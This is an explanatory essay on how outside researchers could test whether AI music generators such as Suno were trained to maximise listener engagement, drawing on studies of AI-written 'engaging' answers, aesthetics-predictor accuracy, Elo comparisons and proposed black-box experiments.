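Asking a generator for its most engaging output can give a misleading picture of how its developers trained it, as the experiment in *Too Good to Be Real?* shows. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked each answer by its votes relative to other answers to the same question. To compare these with AI answers, they chose 900 questions that each had one real answer at each of four engagement levels. Four language models then answered the same questions, aiming for each level in turn.

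One of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and expression (how striking or memorable the wording was). When the models aimed higher, they added explicit claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more striking wording and slightly less explicit logic.

The researchers also trained a program to predict engagement level from these scores. When trained on AI-written answers, it ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. On real answers the correlation was −0.07, and it picked the most popular of four answers 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A program trained on real answers did much better on AI-written ones, with a correlation of 0.76. So the models probably did add some of the features that attract votes, but they added so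 much explicit logic that a program trained on their answers relied on that instead.

A model asked to be engaging relies on whatever idea of engagement it learned in training. That idea may come from writing advice, or from raters who read answers carefully and reward sound reasoning, whereas someone scrolling through a website may vote for a funny story. The instructions may also explain part of the gap. A model asked to write an answer that deserves little engagement might leave out the reasoning, which would make logic seem more important to the model than it is.

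Votes depend on timing, exposure and the author's reputation as well as the text, so the pattern in the real answers doesn't show that less logic would cause more votes. In a separate test, 100 annotators chose the AI-written answer over the matched real one in 60% of comparisons, even though they usually thought the real one was more likely to be human. They often preferred the models' version of engaging writing, although it did not match the voting pattern.

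The same caution applies to songs. If we ask a generator for "a hit that nobody can skip", the result may reflect what "hit" means in the captions it was trained on, so it doesn't tell us whether the developers also used data about which songs listeners skip. Language models are also poor substitutes for listeners in judging the results. When four language models ranked the real answers in the study, their average correlations with the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18.

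### How well aesthetics scores match people's choices

Outsiders who can't afford a listening test often use an aesthetics predictor instead. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictor from Meta Audiobox Aesthetics on 2,515 pairs from MusicPrefs, the collection of human choices described earlier. It measured how often people had chosen the higher-scoring clip, excluding ties.

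For musicality, the predicted usefulness of a clip as material for other work agreed with people's choices 62.3% of the time, and predicted enjoyment did so 60.4% of the time. Production quality was the best predictor of which clip people thought had clearer sound, but it matched their choices only 59.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this agreement very poor, because guessing would be right half the time. Some of the disagreement probably arises because people disagree with each other, as they often did in the MusicRL study.

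An outsider who relies on a predictor instead of human listeners needs many more prompts to detect a preference. Suppose people prefer a new version's song for 60% of prompts, and a predictor matches their choice 62% of the time, with errors that don't favour either version. The predictor will then rate the new version's song higher for 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.38, or about 52.4% of prompts. Detecting so small a difference from 50% takes about 3,400 prompts, while detecting the original preference from human choices takes about 200, with one choice per prompt.

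More prompts won't help if the predictor's errors favour one version, and a developer may have trained the generator on that same predictor. Predictors can also favour generated music in general. Zhang and colleagues found that the average predicted enjoyment of human recordings was 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for MusicGen and 7.3 for another open generator, JASCO. Removing recordings tagged as low quality raised the human average by only 0.04. MusicGen learned by imitation, so scoring above real recordings is not evidence that a generator had reward training.

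### Tests without access to the model

Outsiders can still run useful tests if they collect songs systematically. The table lists four tests, each with a result that would be informative and the main alternative explanation for that result.

| Test | Informative result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions on fixed prompts | Listeners skip less in the first 30 seconds with each release, while their ratings of whole songs stay the same | New training data that happen to have stronger openings |
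| Neutral prompts | Songs have the features of hits although nobody asked for a hit | A corpus of hits, or hidden changes to the prompt |
| Personalisation on and off | Accounts with different histories get different songs from the same prompt | The service remembers users' tastes without trying to increase use |
| Open models with known training | The chosen measure separates reward-trained models from imitators | The open models differ from commercial ones in other ways |

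#### Successive versions

Comparing versions requires an archive, because outside researchers can't sample a retired model. They should choose a few hundred prompts, generate several songs from each on every release, and save all of them with the date and settings. Each prompt should include lyrics and a detailed description of the style. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno uses language models to write lyrics and expand short prompts into musical cues, so with shorter prompts, a new language model could change the songs even if the music model stayed the same.

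Companies sometimes publish their own comparisons. The Decoder's *Suno releases new AI music model v5* gives Suno's Elo scores, which summarise the results of many paired contests, as 1,293 for v5, 1,208 for v4.5+ and 992 for v4. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose v5 over v4.5+ about 62% of the time and over v4 about 85% of the time. But preferring a model in paired choices doesn't mean that people will use it more. Shulman said the size of such a preference is not closely correlated with how much users take to a new model or how much the product grows.

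Comparing v6 with v6-wild avoids the problem of retired models. Suno describes v6 as consistent and v6-wild as more varied, and an outsider could measure how much they differ in variety and which one listeners prefer. If v6 is less varied and listeners prefer it, stronger preference tuning could explain the result, but so could a lower sampling temperature, and Suno has not said what causes the difference.

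#### Neutral prompts

A neutral prompt, such as "a song about rain", shows what a generator does by default. An outside researcher can generate a hundred songs from it and measure the length of the introduction, the time to the first chorus and the variety of genres. The researcher can then ask for something that probably increases skips, such as a two-minute instrumental introduction. If the vocals still begin ten seconds in, the default is hard to override. That might be because a reward favoured early vocals or because long introductions were rare in the training data.

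#### Personalisation

If a service adapts its songs to each user, an outsider can run a small randomised experiment on it. The outsider opens 40 new accounts and randomly splits them into two equal groups, always picking the version with the shorter introduction in one group and the longer in the other. After a few weeks, the outsider submits the same neutral prompts from every account, once with personalisation on and once with it off. If introductions differ between the groups only when personalisation is on, the earlier choices caused the difference.

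A difference between the accounts would be unusually strong evidence for an outsider to obtain, but it would show how the service adapts to a user, not how the developers trained the generator for everyone. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out training on the pooled behaviour of millions of users, because all the accounts would then get the same tuned model. The sample size is the number of accounts, so generating thousands of songs from two accounts would not be enough.

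#### Calibration on open models

None of these measures means much until someone has tested it on generators whose training is known. One team could fine-tune some copies of an open generator on random songs and others on popular songs, and train a third set on an engagement reward. A second team would then try to identify the reward-trained copies from their songs alone.

Suppose the second team's test flags 80% of the reward-trained copies and 30% of the imitators. If we initially thought a commercial generator was equally likely to be either, a positive result would raise the probability that it was reward-trained to 73% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). If the test flags the copies fine-tuned on popular songs as often as the reward-trained ones, the test may only be detecting popular music.

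The error rates may not apply to commercial systems. Many open generators make short clips, while Suno makes whole songs, and a company may combine imitation, preference tuning and engagement rewards in a way that no test copy does. The teams should therefore include copies with mixed training in the calibration and repeat it with more than one open generator.
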